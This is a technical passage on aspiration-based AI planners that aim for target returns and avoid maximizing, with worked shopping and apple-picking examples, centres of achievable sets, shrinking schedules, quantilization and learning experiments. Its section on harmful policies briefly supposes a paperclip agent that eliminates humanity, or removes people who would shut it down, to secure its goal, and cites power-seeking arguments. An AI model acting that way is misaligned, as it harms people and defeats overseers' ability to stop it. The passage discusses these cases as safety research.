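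Much of the gap in theoretical requirements comes from giving every policy the same probability. The linear program in step 2 of the search finds the best weights directly, and Miryoosefi and colleagues could also apply it to their stored policies. Their method can report that a target is unachievable, whereas the search by Dima and colleagues has no stopping rule for that case.

The learner's errors carry over into both methods. With n episodes, the estimation error ε₁ is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times as many episodes per policy. Reference policies learned this way therefore have only approximate totals, and the 2d + 1 passes take longer when the user wants more accuracy. So far, Dima and colleagues report only preliminary learning experiments, which use a single metric and suggest that the approach is viable.

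## Where inside the achievable set should the target lie?

A user who can choose the target has to decide how close it should be to the edge of the achievable set. A planner with a target on the edge has to behave like a maximizer. If the target lies further in, many policies reach it, and the planner can choose among them based on safety. This freedom doesn't guarantee moderate behaviour, though, because extreme policies can average out to moderate expected returns.

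### Targets on the edge

Every boundary point of the achievable set maximizes some weighted sum of the metrics. Each flat side of the set comes from an inequality n · x ≤ b, where n is a vector of weights on the metrics. A boundary point x lies on at least one side, so its weighted sum n · x equals the maximum, b. This also follows directly from the definitions in Luo and Pappas, where a face is the set of points that optimize some linear score and the boundary is the union of all faces smaller than the whole polytope. An interior point maximizes no weighted sum, because a small step in the direction of the weights stays inside the set and raises the sum.

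So a policy whose expected total is a boundary point is optimal for an ordinary one-reward problem, and it can never take an action that lowers the best attainable score in any state it reaches. If it did, switching to the best action would raise the expected score above b, which is impossible. For example, the target (3, 3) maximizes apples minus euros, with a score of 0. The bus costs a euro and adds no apples, and the premium pack's price in euros is three more than the number of apples in it. A planner with this target can never use either, even without an instruction to save money.

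The claim about boundary points concerns only weighted sums of the user's own metrics, and an interior target doesn't maximize the expected value of any such sum. Every deterministic policy does maximize some reward function, for example one that gives 1 for the actions the policy takes and 0 for all others. Heitzig has raised this point himself, and answers that a program can match a maximizer's behaviour without having searched for a maximum.

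Luo and Pappas consider any score, however complicated, that gets strictly worse when one cost rises and the others stay the same. The optimum still lies on the Pareto front, because from an interior point the planner could lower every cost a little. With K costs, a lottery over at most K deterministic policies reaches it. To get an interior target, a user has to ask for one or use a score that favours an intermediate amount, such as one that penalizes the distance from 2.5 apples.

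All this assumes that the achievable set has full dimension. Without the bus and the premium pack, every plan would cost one euro per apple, and the set would collapse to the segment from (0, 0) to (6, 6). Every policy would then maximize apples minus euros, so we would learn nothing from the target doing so. We would instead have to ask whether the target is at one end of the segment.

### How much freedom each target leaves

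We can measure the planner's remaining choice by counting the dimensions of the set of visit tables that hit the target. Without a target, the shopper's tables have four dimensions. The target (2.5, 4) adds one equation for apples and one for euros, so two dimensions remain. Subtracting these two equations gives

x(home, bus) + 3 · x(market, premium) = 1.5

The household has asked to spend 1.5 euros more than its apples need to cost, and bus fares and premium packs are the only ways to do that. The tables that satisfy all the equations form a pentagon with these corners:

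| Stay | Walk | Bus | One pack | Two packs | Premium pack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 | 0 | 3/10 | 7/30 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |

The probability of taking the bus can be anything from 0 to 1. A household that distrusts buses could choose the third or fourth row, and one that hates coming home without apples could choose the fourth or fifth, where only one trip in six ends without them.

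To reach the edge point (3, 3), the shopper must never take the bus or buy the premium pack. The shopper stays at home with probability t, walks to buy two packs with the same probability, and otherwise walks to buy one pack. Any t from 0 to 1/2 works, so the solutions form a one-dimensional set. The only way to reach the corner (6, 6) is to walk and buy two packs every time.

Even the single dimension at (3, 3) arises only because three plans happen to lie on that edge. The other three edges contain two plans each, so a target such as (4.5, 6) fixes the whole table. That is probably the usual case, because Li and colleagues showed that the policies at the ends of an edge usually differ in a single state, which leaves only one way to mix them.

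The difference in how many dimensions the targets leave free grows with the size of the model. Fifty states with three actions each give a table with 100 dimensions, if the planner can reach all the states. An interior target for two metrics leaves 98 free, while a corner usually leaves none. A target with a tolerance leaves all 100 free, because it adds inequalities rather than equations. In small models, an interior target may also leave none. The shopper at the market has three possible purchases, which give two dimensions, and an exact target for apples and euros uses both. This is why the exact target (3.75, 4.5) fixed all three purchase probabilities for the shopper who arrived by bus.

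### How far is the target from the edge?

The distance from a target x to a side n · x ≤ b is the slack, b − n · x, divided by the length of n. The smallest of these distances is the target's margin, which says how far the target could move in any direction and still be achievable. For (2.5, 4), the four sides give:

| Limit | Slack | Distance | Slack as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 euro per apple | 1.5 | 1.06 | 50% |
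| At most 6 euros | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| At most 3 euros more than the number of apples | 1.5 | 1.06 | 50% |
| At most 2.5 euros per apple | 2.25 | 0.84 | 25% |

The margin is therefore about 0.84. The household could widen its tolerance from 0.25 to 0.64 on both metrics before any part of the square became unachievable. A margin also leaves room for errors in the computed set and for shrinking as the planner passes the target on.

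A distance of 0.84 has no clear unit, since it combines apples with euros. The last column instead divides the slack by the difference between the highest and lowest achievable values of n · x, which gives a share that doesn't depend on the choice of units. The smallest share over the sides is also a lower bound for every other direction, so under any weighting of apples and euros, the target's score is at least a quarter of the way from the best achievable score to the worst.

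### Four kinds of centre

If margins are good, it is tempting to aim for the middle of the achievable set. There are several middles to choose from:

| Centre | Definition | Position (apples, euros) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex average | The mean of the corners | (2.75, 4.25) | 0.97 |
| Centroid | The centre of mass of the region | (2.81, 3.95) | 0.81 |
| Chebyshev centre | The centre of the largest circle that fits | Anywhere from (2.90, 4.40) to (3.44, 4.94) | 1.06 |
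| Analytic centre | The point with the largest product of slacks | (2.86, 3.70) | 0.59 |

The centres differ by more than a euro. The Chebyshev centre isn't unique, because the largest inscribed circle can slide between two parallel sides. The household's own target, which was chosen without considering centres, has a larger margin than the centroid or the analytic centre.

The anchor point that a planner traces from step to step is also a centre, but of the aspiration set. Dima and colleagues note that any other standard centre would work as well as their vertex average, and the earlier sketch in *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* uses the centre of mass. The choice does no harm there because the guarantee holds for every anchor in the set, but it matters more when a centre is used to set the planner's target.

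Counting money in cents changes none of the policies and leaves three of the centres where they were. The Chebyshev centre moves, because a cent now counts as much as an apple. It can now lie anywhere from 3.5 apples for 5 euros to 4.485 apples for 5.985 euros. The second point is only 1.5 cents below the most the shopper can spend, so a target there would nearly maximize expenditure. Li and colleagues describe the same problem for weighted sums, where an objective on a large scale can dominate the score even if its weight is small.

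The other centres fail when the planner gains new options. If the market starts selling crates of 30 apples for 30 euros, the achievable set extends to (30, 30). The vertex average moves to (8.75, 10.25) and the centroid to about (10.7, 11.7), though the household still wants two or three apples. If a planner could cool the planet by 50 degrees or warm it by 20, the middle of its range would be 15 degrees of cooling. These centres depend on the most extreme things the planner could do, so a more capable planner would have different ones for the same task.

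Some centres also depend on how the set is described. A second corner close to an existing one pulls the vertex average towards both, and listing the same limit twice pushes the analytic centre away from it. The centroid has neither weakness, and by a theorem of Minkowski and Radon its share of the range in every direction is always at least 1/(d + 1), which is a third for two metrics and a sixth for five. But the crate moves the centroid and also reduces the smallest share for the household's target from 25% to 5%, though the order has not changed.

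I would therefore choose among interior points based only on the user's wishes, and use the margin to check that the chosen point isn't too close to an edge.

### Extremes that average out

A target restricts only the average return, even when it lies deep inside the achievable set. For example, the shopper can reach (2.5, 4) with a lottery over staying at home, buying two packs and buying the premium pack. Each of these options gives a corner of the achievable set, so on every trip the shopper acts like a maximizer of some weighted sum. Every interior point has such a lottery over corners.

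Moving the target towards the middle of the achievable set can increase the variance of the total. Suppose there is one metric, and the agent follows the maximizing policy with probability p and the minimizing policy otherwise. If each policy's total is certain, the variance is p(1 − p) times the squared width of the achievable interval, which is largest at p = 1/2, when the target is in the centre. For a shopper who can get between 0 and 6 apples, a target of 5.5 gives a variance of 2.75, and a target of 3 gives a variance of 9. For a planner that meets its climate target on average by choosing randomly between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, the most central target would make the two disasters equally likely.

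Heitzig and his collaborators call this lottery catastrophic for safety. They instead propose the stepwise method, which mixes actions only when the chosen action can't meet the target and leaves room for safety criteria and some randomness.

The reply shows that the planner doesn't have to use extremes, but the guarantee doesn't rule them out, because the lottery between corners meets the same condition on the expected total as the stepwise plan. Clipping can also turn the planner into a pure minimizer or maximizer partway through, and a planner with few actions may have no alternative. Heitzig has described target-based decisions as potentially necessary for safety, but not a complete plan for it.

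Users can also exclude the extremes by adding a metric. The square of the number of apples is 9 after buying three apples and 36 after buying six, so its expected total measures how spread out the outcomes are. Among the tables that hit (2.5, 4), this total ranges from 7.5, when the shopper never buys two packs, to 12.9. An upper limit of 8 would keep the shopper from buying two packs on 3% or more of trips. The limit leaves the planner less freedom, and the user has to choose the right metric in advance.

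### Fourteen apples in a week

A planner that prefers moderate actions needs a way to measure moderation, which Heitzig and his collaborators found harder than it looks. In their example, the planner has seven days to come home with fourteen apples. Each day it can harvest up to six apples or eat up to six, so at the start it can achieve totals from −42 to 42. The target is well inside this range, and harvesting two apples a day would reach it at an even pace.

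They tried two scores, each 0 in the middle of a range and 1 at either end. One measures where an action's target lies in its achievable interval. On the first day, harvesting a apples leaves 14 − a to collect out of a possible 36, so this score is ((14 − a)/36)². The other measures how extreme the day's harvest is, and equals (a/6)².

| What the planner minimizes | Apples harvested on days 1 to 7 |
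|---|---|
| Extremity of the target | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Extremity of the harvest | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum of the two, with raw squared distances | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more on a later day |
| Sum of the two, each scaled to its range | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, then 4 and 5 in either order |
| The worse of the two scaled scores | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

The first planner works as hard as it can for two days and then rests. Harvesting early brings the remaining target close to zero, which is the middle of what it could still do, so its preference for staying central drives it to an extreme action. The second planner does nothing for four days because that is the least extreme harvest, and then has to work as hard as it can at the end.

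Adding the scores doesn't fix this. The team's calculation adds the raw squared distances and gives the third row, with six apples on the first day. But the team defines both scores relative to their ranges, and with that scaling the planner procrastinates instead. Whether it rushes or delays therefore depends on the units.

The team blames the failures on scores that cover only the next step, and proposes scores that cover the rest of the episode, such as the expected distance between the final state and the initial one. But the method in the last row of the table also uses scores that cover only the next step. It judges each action by the worse of its two scores, which is the strictest of several ways the team lists for limiting trade-offs between criteria. The worse score is smallest when the two are equal, and solving (14 − a)/36 = a/6 gives two apples on the first day and every day after.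 Much of the failure therefore came from letting a good value on one score offset a bad value on the other.

One simple example in a known, deterministic world is little evidence for a general rule. The team also warns that any combined safety score may omit something important and so become another misspecified objective. It would therefore choose actions at random and use the score only to make some likelier than others. It suggests fixing the ratio between the probabilities of the most and least likely actions, so that the planner's choices never become too deterministic.

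### Thresholds

An instruction such as "at least 4.5 apples" defines a target set that reaches the edge of the achievable set. The higher the threshold, the less room it leaves for policies other than the maximizer's. If the shopper walks to the market every time, a threshold of 4.5 apples requires buying two packs on at least half of the trips, a threshold of 5.9 requires it on about 97%, and a threshold of 6 requires it always. Less reliable ways of travelling raise these numbers.

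The same holds for bounds on the probability of an event, where Dima and colleagues keep lower bounds below 1 and upper bounds above 0. Even a modest-looking goal can lead an agent to seek an extreme probability. One of Heitzig's critics pointed out that an agent asked for only a billion paperclips might eliminate humanity to make its success as certain as possible. Heitzig replied that the instruction should include a success probability well below 100%, so that the agent doesn't maximize its chance of success.

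Whether a target is well below the maximum depends on what is achievable. A shopper who can only take the bus gets to the market two thirds of the time, so apples on two trips out of three, a target that sounds modest, is already the maximum for that shopper. The user has to compare the requested probability with the highest achievable one, which takes one weighted-sum query to find.

### Are harmful policies rare?

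The argument for interior targets assumes that the planner will not use its freedom badly. Dima and colleagues expect even a random choice among adequate actions to give some protection. Heitzig was more doubtful in an online discussion of the project. He wrote that unsafe ways of fulfilling a goal might be too common for a uniformly random choice among policies to avoid them, and gave this as his reason for wanting explicit safety criteria.

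The two positions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish actions from policies. If only one adequate action in a thousand is harmful, a planner that chooses among adequate actions at random for a thousand steps still has about a 63% chance of taking at least one harmful action. The real share of harmful actions is harder to estimate because an action can be harmless in itself and still be part of a harmful policy.

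The critic who raised the paperclip example thought that maximization was the wrong thing to worry about. An agent whose goal is to make a few trillion paperclips already conflicts with people who would shut it down, and removing them may be the surest way to succeed. Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem, but attributed them to the people who assign the tasks, and argued that a system should reject a task that is likely to interfere with what other people want.

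The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that agents tend to seek power under many decision rules, including satisficing and quantilizing. Heitzig accepted the argument for those two rules. He read the more general claim as a counting argument that seems to assume the agent picks uniformly from some set of policies, and replied that it doesn't apply to a planner that selects by safety criteria. The strength of that reply depends on the criteria, and the argument would still apply to a planner that chose uniformly, wherever its target lay.

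The share of harmful policies also need not fall as the target moves inwards. Suppose the household is really worried about the bus, because the driver is reckless. At the edge point (3, 3) the shopper never takes the bus. At (2.5, 4) the shopper may take it on every trip, and a planner with no information about the driver has no reason to avoid it.

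## How does the target set change size during an episode?

The shopper's square allows a tolerance of 0.25 on each side of 2.5 apples and 4 euros. An episode ends with one total and no choices left, so the tolerance must shrink to zero by then. The guarantee on the expected total holds for any shrinking factor between 0 and 1, so the planner can keep the set as large as the next reference simplex allows or shrink it sooner.

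### Room now or room later

Dima and colleagues describe a trade-off in the size of the target sets. Larger sets leave the planner more acceptable behaviour to choose from in later steps, but smaller sets give it more freedom in the current step, because the weighted sum of small action-aspirations fits more easily inside the state-aspiration.

The earlier inequality for a side at distance b from the centre in direction n shows how much freedom the planner gains. Rearranged, with zᵢ and rᵢ again as candidate i's shift and shrinking factor, it reads

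n · Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ ≤ b · (1 − Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ)

The left-hand side is how far the average target moves towards the side. If no copy shrinks, the right-hand side is 0 and the movements have to cancel exactly. If the copies keep 70% of their width on average, the average target may move 30% of the way to the side.

Suppose again that the household would like to walk, and that the planner can balance this by staying at home or by walking to buy the premium pack. The table shows what happens when the planner shrinks the target that goes with the freely chosen walk:

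| Width kept | Target at the market (apples, euros) | Probability of the free walk | Probability of buying one pack there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 to 3.5, 4.25 to 4.75 | 64% | 42% to 58% |
| 71% | 3 to 3.35, 4.27 to 4.63 | 72% | 46% to 58% |
| 0% | exactly 3, exactly 4.33 | 92% | 56% |

A household that cares mostly about walking should give up the whole tolerance at home, but one that wants some choice at the market, for example because one pack is easier to carry, should keep it.

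### A schedule for shrinking

Dima and colleagues suggest capping the shrinking factor at each step at

r_max = (1 − 1/T)^(1/d)

where T is the number of steps left and d the number of metrics. Scaling a d-dimensional set by r multiplies its volume by rᵈ, so each step leaves the fraction 1 − 1/T of the volume. If the episode starts with N steps, the fraction left after k of them is

(N−1)/N · (N−2)/(N−1) · … · (N−k)/(N−k+1) = (N−k)/N

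When the factors are multiplied together, each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the volume falls linearly, by a tenth of the original per step in a ten-step episode. At the last step, T is 1 and the factor is 0, so the target set shrinks to a single point. The shopping trip has two steps and two metrics, so the factor at home is √½ ≈ 0.71, as shown in the middle row of the table above.

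The schedule sets only an upper limit on the volume. If a copy must shrink further to fit into a small reference simplex, the volume drops below the scheduled line and then decreases linearly from that lower value.

An even loss of volume is not an even loss of width, and by the inequality above it is the width that buys freedom in the current step. For a ten-step episode, the width left is:

| Steps taken | Volume | Width, one metric | Width, two metrics | Width, eight metrics |
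|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 32% | 75% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With eight metrics, the planner gains almost nothing in the early steps and loses three quarters of the target set's width in the last step, when it may have few actions left to mix. Using a factor of 1 − 1/T for any number of metrics would spread this loss evenly across the steps, and the guarantee would still hold.

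### Clipping instead of shrinking

Dima and colleagues call the variant that cuts off the protruding parts of a set, and leaves the rest at full size, clipping. (For a single target number, clipping keeps its earlier meaning.)

Shrinking and clipping give different results for the shopper's second reason to walk, the premium pack at (3, 6). A copy of the square centred there covers 2.75 to 3.25 apples and 5.75 to 6.25 euros, but only a quarter of it lies inside the walking triangle. Shrinking the copy around its centre reduces it to the point (3, 6), so the shopper must buy the premium pack. Clipping keeps the quarter inside the triangle, which covers 3 to 3.25 apples and 5.75 to 6 euros, so the shopper may buy something else on up to one visit in six.

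This extra room at the market leaves less freedom at home. With the clipped target as a counterweight, the highest possible probability of the freely chosen walk falls from 64% to 57%, because the larger set takes up more of the square.

Clipping also adds up to d + 1 sides per cut. After ten cuts, a box for ten metrics could go from 20 sides to 130, and a ten-dimensional polytope with 130 sides can have about 240 million corners. The supplement's version recomputes the corners after every cut. Dima and colleagues expect it to be slower than shrinking, though they have not analysed its running time.

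The planner seems able to do without the corners, however. To check that a mixture stays behind a side of the state-aspiration, it only needs to know how far each action-aspiration extends in that side's direction. A small linear program can find this from the list of sides alone. With 130 sides and twelve candidates, the planner would solve 1,560 of these programs per step, which is slow but feasible. The vertex average also needs the corners, so the planner would have to use another centre as its anchor.

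With two metrics none of this matters much, because a polygon has as many corners as sides.

### One run on a grid

Dima and colleagues published a video of one episode that uses the shrinking schedule. The agent starts in the middle of a 5×5 grid and has ten steps. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Each cell has two numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the agent receives both numbers from the cell it moves to. The target is a square in the space of the two metrics.

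The video adds the Deltas received so far to each remaining target, so that targets from different steps can be compared. The square shrinks smoothly to a point inside the original square. Nothing remains to be collected at the end of an episode, so this point is the total the agent actually got. The guarantee covers only the expected total, but in this episode the actual total also landed in the original square.

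One run can't show that this happens in general. Mixing actions can deliberately move the sum of what the agent has received and the centre of its remaining target, but the inequality above limits the average movement to the amount by which the set shrinks. The sum also moves by chance, through the draw between candidate actions and through the environment's response. These chance movements average zero, but the guarantee doesn't limit their size. The description of the grid mentions no randomness in the moves, so the agent's own draws were probably the only source of drift. In an environment with large random Deltas, the sum could land far outside the square on most runs while the planner still met its target in expectation.

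A better test would count how often the total lands in the square over many random grids, with and without the schedule.

### Realized and expected totals

How far the total in a single episode strays from the target depends partly on how the planner passes its targets from one step to the next. In the earlier example of buying one apple over two days, rescaling the target for each action gives 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, while clipping it can give exactly one apple every time. Both rules average one apple, so both satisfy the guarantee on the expected total.

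The gap between rescaling and clipping widens in longer episodes. Suppose the planner wants five apples over ten days and can buy at most one a day. Rescaling amounts to tossing a coin each day, which gives exactly five apples only about 25% of the time. Clipping gives five every time, because the planner can choose freely each day until it has five apples or must buy one every remaining day to reach five.

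The post *aspiration based q learning* reports the same waste for an agent that uses the same relative position λ throughout the episode. In its example, the agent could reach a target of 2 for certain by maximizing in the first step and minimizing in the second. With the same λ in both steps, it has to toss a coin twice. But reaching the target exactly has a drawback here too, because an agent that switches from maximizing to minimizing is hardly moderate. The post therefore adds a parameter that keeps consecutive positions close together.

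According to the discussion below the post, an agent that pursues many such goals should meet them on average by the law of large numbers, if the returns are bounded and the random parts of the tasks are sufficiently independent.

Under the shopper's stepwise plan, the number of apples has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so it takes about 260 trips, or five years of weekly shopping, before the average is 95% likely to be within 0.25 of the expected 2.5. The household can do better by deducting any surplus from its next target. The errors then cancel instead of accumulating, as long as the corrected targets remain achievable.

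### When "at least" acquires an upper limit

In the single-metric example, a planner asked for at least 2.5 apples starts as a satisficer. After a bus ride, its target at the market is [3.5, 5.5] apples, and buying two packs for certain would overshoot it.

This happens because the planner gives every successor a target interval as wide as the bus's, [2, 4]. If the bus fails, the shopper has no choices left, so the width has no use. At the market, the achievable interval is 3 wide but the target interval is only 2 wide. In general, the upper limit can appear when a successor's achievable interval is wider than the interval of the action that led there.

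Dima and colleagues present this as a way of avoiding maximization more often than a satisficer would. It answers one standard objection to satisficing. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since maximizing is an effective way to satisfice. A shopper with the target [3.5, 5.5] can't hand over to a maximizer, because the result would miss the target. But this protection depends on the route. If the shopper walks, the achievable interval is [3, 6] both before and after arrival, the target at the market is also [3, 6], and the shopper may still buy two packs every time.

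The shrinking schedule removes this dependence. With one metric and two steps left, it halves the interval around its midpoint. The walker's target becomes [3.375, 5.125], so the walker can buy two packs at most 71% of the time. A user who wanted only a minimum would be worse off.

The planner can keep the threshold open at the top by tracing both ends of the interval instead of copying its width. The bus interval [2, 4] then becomes [3, 6] at the market. Dima and colleagues call the result quantilization behaviour, meaning that every achievable expected total above the threshold can still occur. The change works only for one metric, because with several, tracing a whole set can break the guarantee, as in the orchard and charity box example.

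Even then, the planner would lack the base distribution that limits the harm a quantilizer can do. In Jessica Taylor's proposal, as MIRI describes it, a quantilizer chooses from the top few percent of actions in a base distribution, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q therefore makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution (Carey 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*).

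Suppose that in the past the household stayed at home 50% of the time, walked for one pack 40% of the time and walked for two packs 10% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 that ranks these options by apples would buy two packs 40% of the time, the most its cap allows, and one pack otherwise, for an average of 4.2 apples. The planner with the traced interval could buy two packs on every trip. Drawing its candidate actions from the household's record would not impose the cap, because the planner afterwards adjusts their probabilities to meet the target. It would need the cap as a constraint, and some thresholds would then be out of reach, such as an average of 5 apples with q = 0.25.

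Whether the cap helps depends on the base distribution. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks (a car on a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game) in which the reward was a deliberately poor proxy for the true objective. In all three, the quantilizers scored higher on that objective than agents that maximized the proxy. However, they clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01.

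## What happens when the achievable set is misjudged?

The guarantee on the expected total holds only if the planner's figures are correct. Suppose the shopper aims for 2.5 apples and 4 euros and takes the bus, which the planner believes will reach the market with probability 2/3. The true probability is 1/3. If the bus arrives, the planner aims for 3.75 apples and 4.5 euros at the market, as before, but it gets there only half as often as planned. The true expected total is

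(0, 1) + ⅓ · (3.75, 4.5) = (1.25, 2.5)

The shopper brings home half the intended apples, and the total lies far outside the aspiration square. They could still have reached the target without the bus by staying at home with probability 1/3, walking to buy two packs with probability 1/6 and walking to buy the premium pack with probability 1/2, which gives (2.5, 4). If the bus were perfectly reliable, the same planner would bring home 3.75 apples for 5.5 euros. The shopper can't detect the mistake from a single trip, because the bus sometimes fails under either probability.

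With the true probability, the corner of the achievable set at (2, 5) moves to (1, 3). The believed set and the true set both have an area of 10.5, but they contain different points. The believed set includes 2 apples for 4.75 euros, although the most that can be spent on 2 apples is 4.50. It excludes 1 apple for 3 euros, although riding the bus and buying the premium pack gives that result. So one wrong number makes the set too large in one place and too small in another. With a single metric, the set is an interval, and each end can only be too high or too low. For apples after boarding the bus, the believed interval is [2, 4] and the true one is [1, 2].

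### Where the errors come from

In the bus example, the error was in the transition model. The planner calculated correctly from that model, so more computation would not have helped. The weighted-sum queries that confirm the edges of the achievable set would have confirmed the wrong edges, because they rely on the same model.

A planner without a model has to learn its values from experience, often with a neural network, and such values are noisy. The noise tends to make the interval too wide, because the largest of several noisy values is usually too high and the smallest too low. Suppose every purchase at a stall yields three apples, and each learned value is one apple too high or too low, independently and with equal probability. The larger of two such values averages 3.5, the largest of ten averages almost 4, and the smallest of ten averages about 2. A planner that uses the largest and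 smallest of ten values as the ends of its interval would typically treat anything from 2 to 4 apples as achievable, even though every choice yields three.

This effect makes learning algorithms underestimate an expected cost that they have to keep below a limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost estimates of two such algorithms with the true costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found that the estimates were consistently and significantly too low during training in several environments. Actions that break the limit then look safe, so the agent takes them, and the Bellman recursion carries the error back to earlier states.

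The third source of error is an unfinished calculation. Suppose a planner with a correct model can collect a reward between 0 and 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the true interval of expected returns is [0, 10]. If the planner starts value iteration from zero, it computes [0, 6.5] after 10 rounds and [0, 8.8] after 20. Starting from too high a guess would make the interval too large. Learning agents have the same problem, since a network that begins with values near zero needs many updates to raise them.

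### Ten rounds of picking apples

The following model is a constructed illustration. In each of ten rounds, a worker chooses an effort from 0 to 1 and picks that many apples. The target is 4. The planner believes that full effort yields c apples per round, so in each round it chooses the effort

(remaining target) / (c × rounds left)

or 1 if this comes out higher. It then subtracts the apples actually picked from the target. Its belief about c never changes.

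| Believed maximum per round | Effort in round 1 | Round 4 | Round 7 | Round 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 (correct) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| c = 0.5 (set too small) | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0 | 4.00 |
| c = 2 (set too large) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 3.30 |

The pessimistic planner starts with near-maximal effort because it estimates that 4 apples is close to the most it can get. Each round brings in twice what it predicted, so it reduces its effort, and in the last round it does nothing. Its total is exactly right, but a user who asked for moderation wanted to avoid this swing from near-maximal effort to none. The optimistic planner makes little effort at first and more later, and finishes about 0.70 short.

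The pessimist can recover because it can stop. If the worker had to exert an effort of at least 0.3 in each round, the target of 4 would still be achievable, but the pessimist would end with 4.67. Longer episodes help the optimist somewhat. Over 100 rounds with a target of 40, it misses by about 4.2 apples, which is 11% of the target instead of 18%.

A planner that rescales does much worse here, because rescaling doesn't account for the apples actually picked. The relative position stays where it started, at 0.8 for the pessimist and 0.2 for the optimist, so the totals are 8 and 2. The two rules would agree here if the values were correct, but when the values are wrong, subtraction corrects most of the error and rescaling corrects none.

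Subtraction can still miss targets when chance matters, even with perfect values, so it isn't the better rule in general. It also couldn't have helped the bus rider, whose trip ends when the bus fails.

A wrong belief also affects which requests the planner accepts. Suppose the user asks for 7 apples. The pessimist believes that at most 5 are possible, so if it first cuts the request to what it thinks is achievable, as the guarantee requires, it delivers 5. If the user asks for 12, the optimist accepts because it believes it could get 20. It starts with an effort of 0.6 and ends with 8.2 apples, fewer than the 10 it would have picked at full effort throughout.

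### Learning agents in 2023

Dumas saw the pessimist's behaviour in practice during the 2023 internship that produced the rescaling rule. The agents were variants of Q-learning and DQN. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by repeatedly moving the estimate towards the reward received plus the value of the next state, and DQN stores these estimates in a neural network. The three small test environments were a boat race on a grid, an empty room with an exit, and a repeated bandit, in which the agent chooses between several arms for a fixed number of rounds and each arm gives its own reward plus random noise. Dumas scaled the rewards so that a maximizer would get 1.

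The first agents used a fixed relative position λ. Their updates set the value of the next state to the point a fraction λ of the way from its lowest to its highest action value, whereas Q-learning uses the highest. The average return rose linearly with λ in the bandit and looked quadratic in the boat race. In the empty room the curve was roughly quadratic too, but it was noisy and dropped at λ = 1, where the agent should have maximized return. Plain DQN was also unstable in that room.

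The next agents took the target itself as input and rescaled it at each step. They had to learn three sets of values at once, one for their own policy and two for the ends of the interval. All three depended on the policy, and the policy depended on all three. In the bandit, learning went through recognizable stages, whatever the target:

1. The values start out too low, so the agent thinks the target is almost out of reach. It picks the best arms from the beginning of each episode and overshoots.
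2. Later in training it learns that it overshoots, and it avoids reward towards the end of the episode.
3. The average return comes down until it is close to the target.

The second row of the ten-round table shows this case. The final average looks like success, and a test that recorded only average returns would not have shown how the agent reached it.

Low values caused a second difficulty in the bandit. When the target was higher than every stored value, the agent clipped it to the highest one and lost the excess. Dumas fixed this by adding the excess to the next target, but the fix also gave the agent an incentive to maximize early in training, while its values were small.

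Dumas also tried blends of the two rules, with a parameter ρ that ran from 0 for pure subtraction to 1 for pure rescaling. He tested each setting on ten targets and scored it by the root-mean-square gap between target and average return. Settings with a small ρ did clearly better. The parameter that keeps consecutive relative positions close together had no predictable effect.

At the end of the internship, Dumas had two agents with fixed relative positions, one low and one high, learn the ends of the interval on their own. A third policy used these values to pursue whatever target the user set, so the target could change without new training. After 100,000 training steps in the bandit and the boat race, both agents had settled on their final policies, but their value estimates were still too low. Rescaling lagged behind subtraction at that point but had caught up after 1 million steps, while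 the results with subtraction had not changed.

The extra 900,000 steps barely changed which actions the two agents preferred, but they made the size of the values more accurate, which rescaling had needed. The design still performed poorly in the empty room. Dumas suspected, but didn't test, that the low agent had mostly learned about standing in the top-left corner and the high agent about walking to the exit, so neither had good values for the states in between.

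This was two months of work on small problems. They suited subtraction because the two grids are deterministic and, in the bandit, earlier luck doesn't affect the rewards still available.

### Why a maximizer can live with bad values

A maximizer uses its values only to find the best action, so they can all be wrong as long as the best action still has the highest value. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) shows that if no value is off by more than Λ, the errors can change the chosen action only in states where the best action is better than the second-best by at most 2Λ. At the market, two packs give three more apples than one, so a shopper who wants as many apples as possible still chooses correctly if each value is off by less than 1.5 apples.

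A planner with a target has to know how much each action yields. The next table shows a shopper at the market who wants 3.75 apples on average and chooses between one pack and two:

| Stored values (one pack, two packs) | Maximizer buys | Planner with a target buys | Apples it gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 (correct) | Two packs | Two packs with probability 1/4 | 3.75 |
| 1.5 and 3 (half the truth) | Two packs | Two packs always | 6 |
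| 2 and 5 (one too low) | Two packs | Two packs with probability 7/12 | 4.75 |
| 4 and 7 (one too high) | Two packs | One pack always | 3 |

The ranking is correct in every row, so the errors don't affect the maximizer. The planner with a target is right only in the first row. In the second row it maximizes, because its modest target lies above every return it estimates to be achievable. Underestimating the achievable set is therefore the worse error for a planner chosen because it doesn't maximize.

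Subtraction lies between the two cases. According to Dumas, to succeed, Q-learning needs the best action to have the highest estimated value, an agent that rescales needs accurate values, and an agent that subtracts needs either accurate values or a chance to recover from an overshoot.

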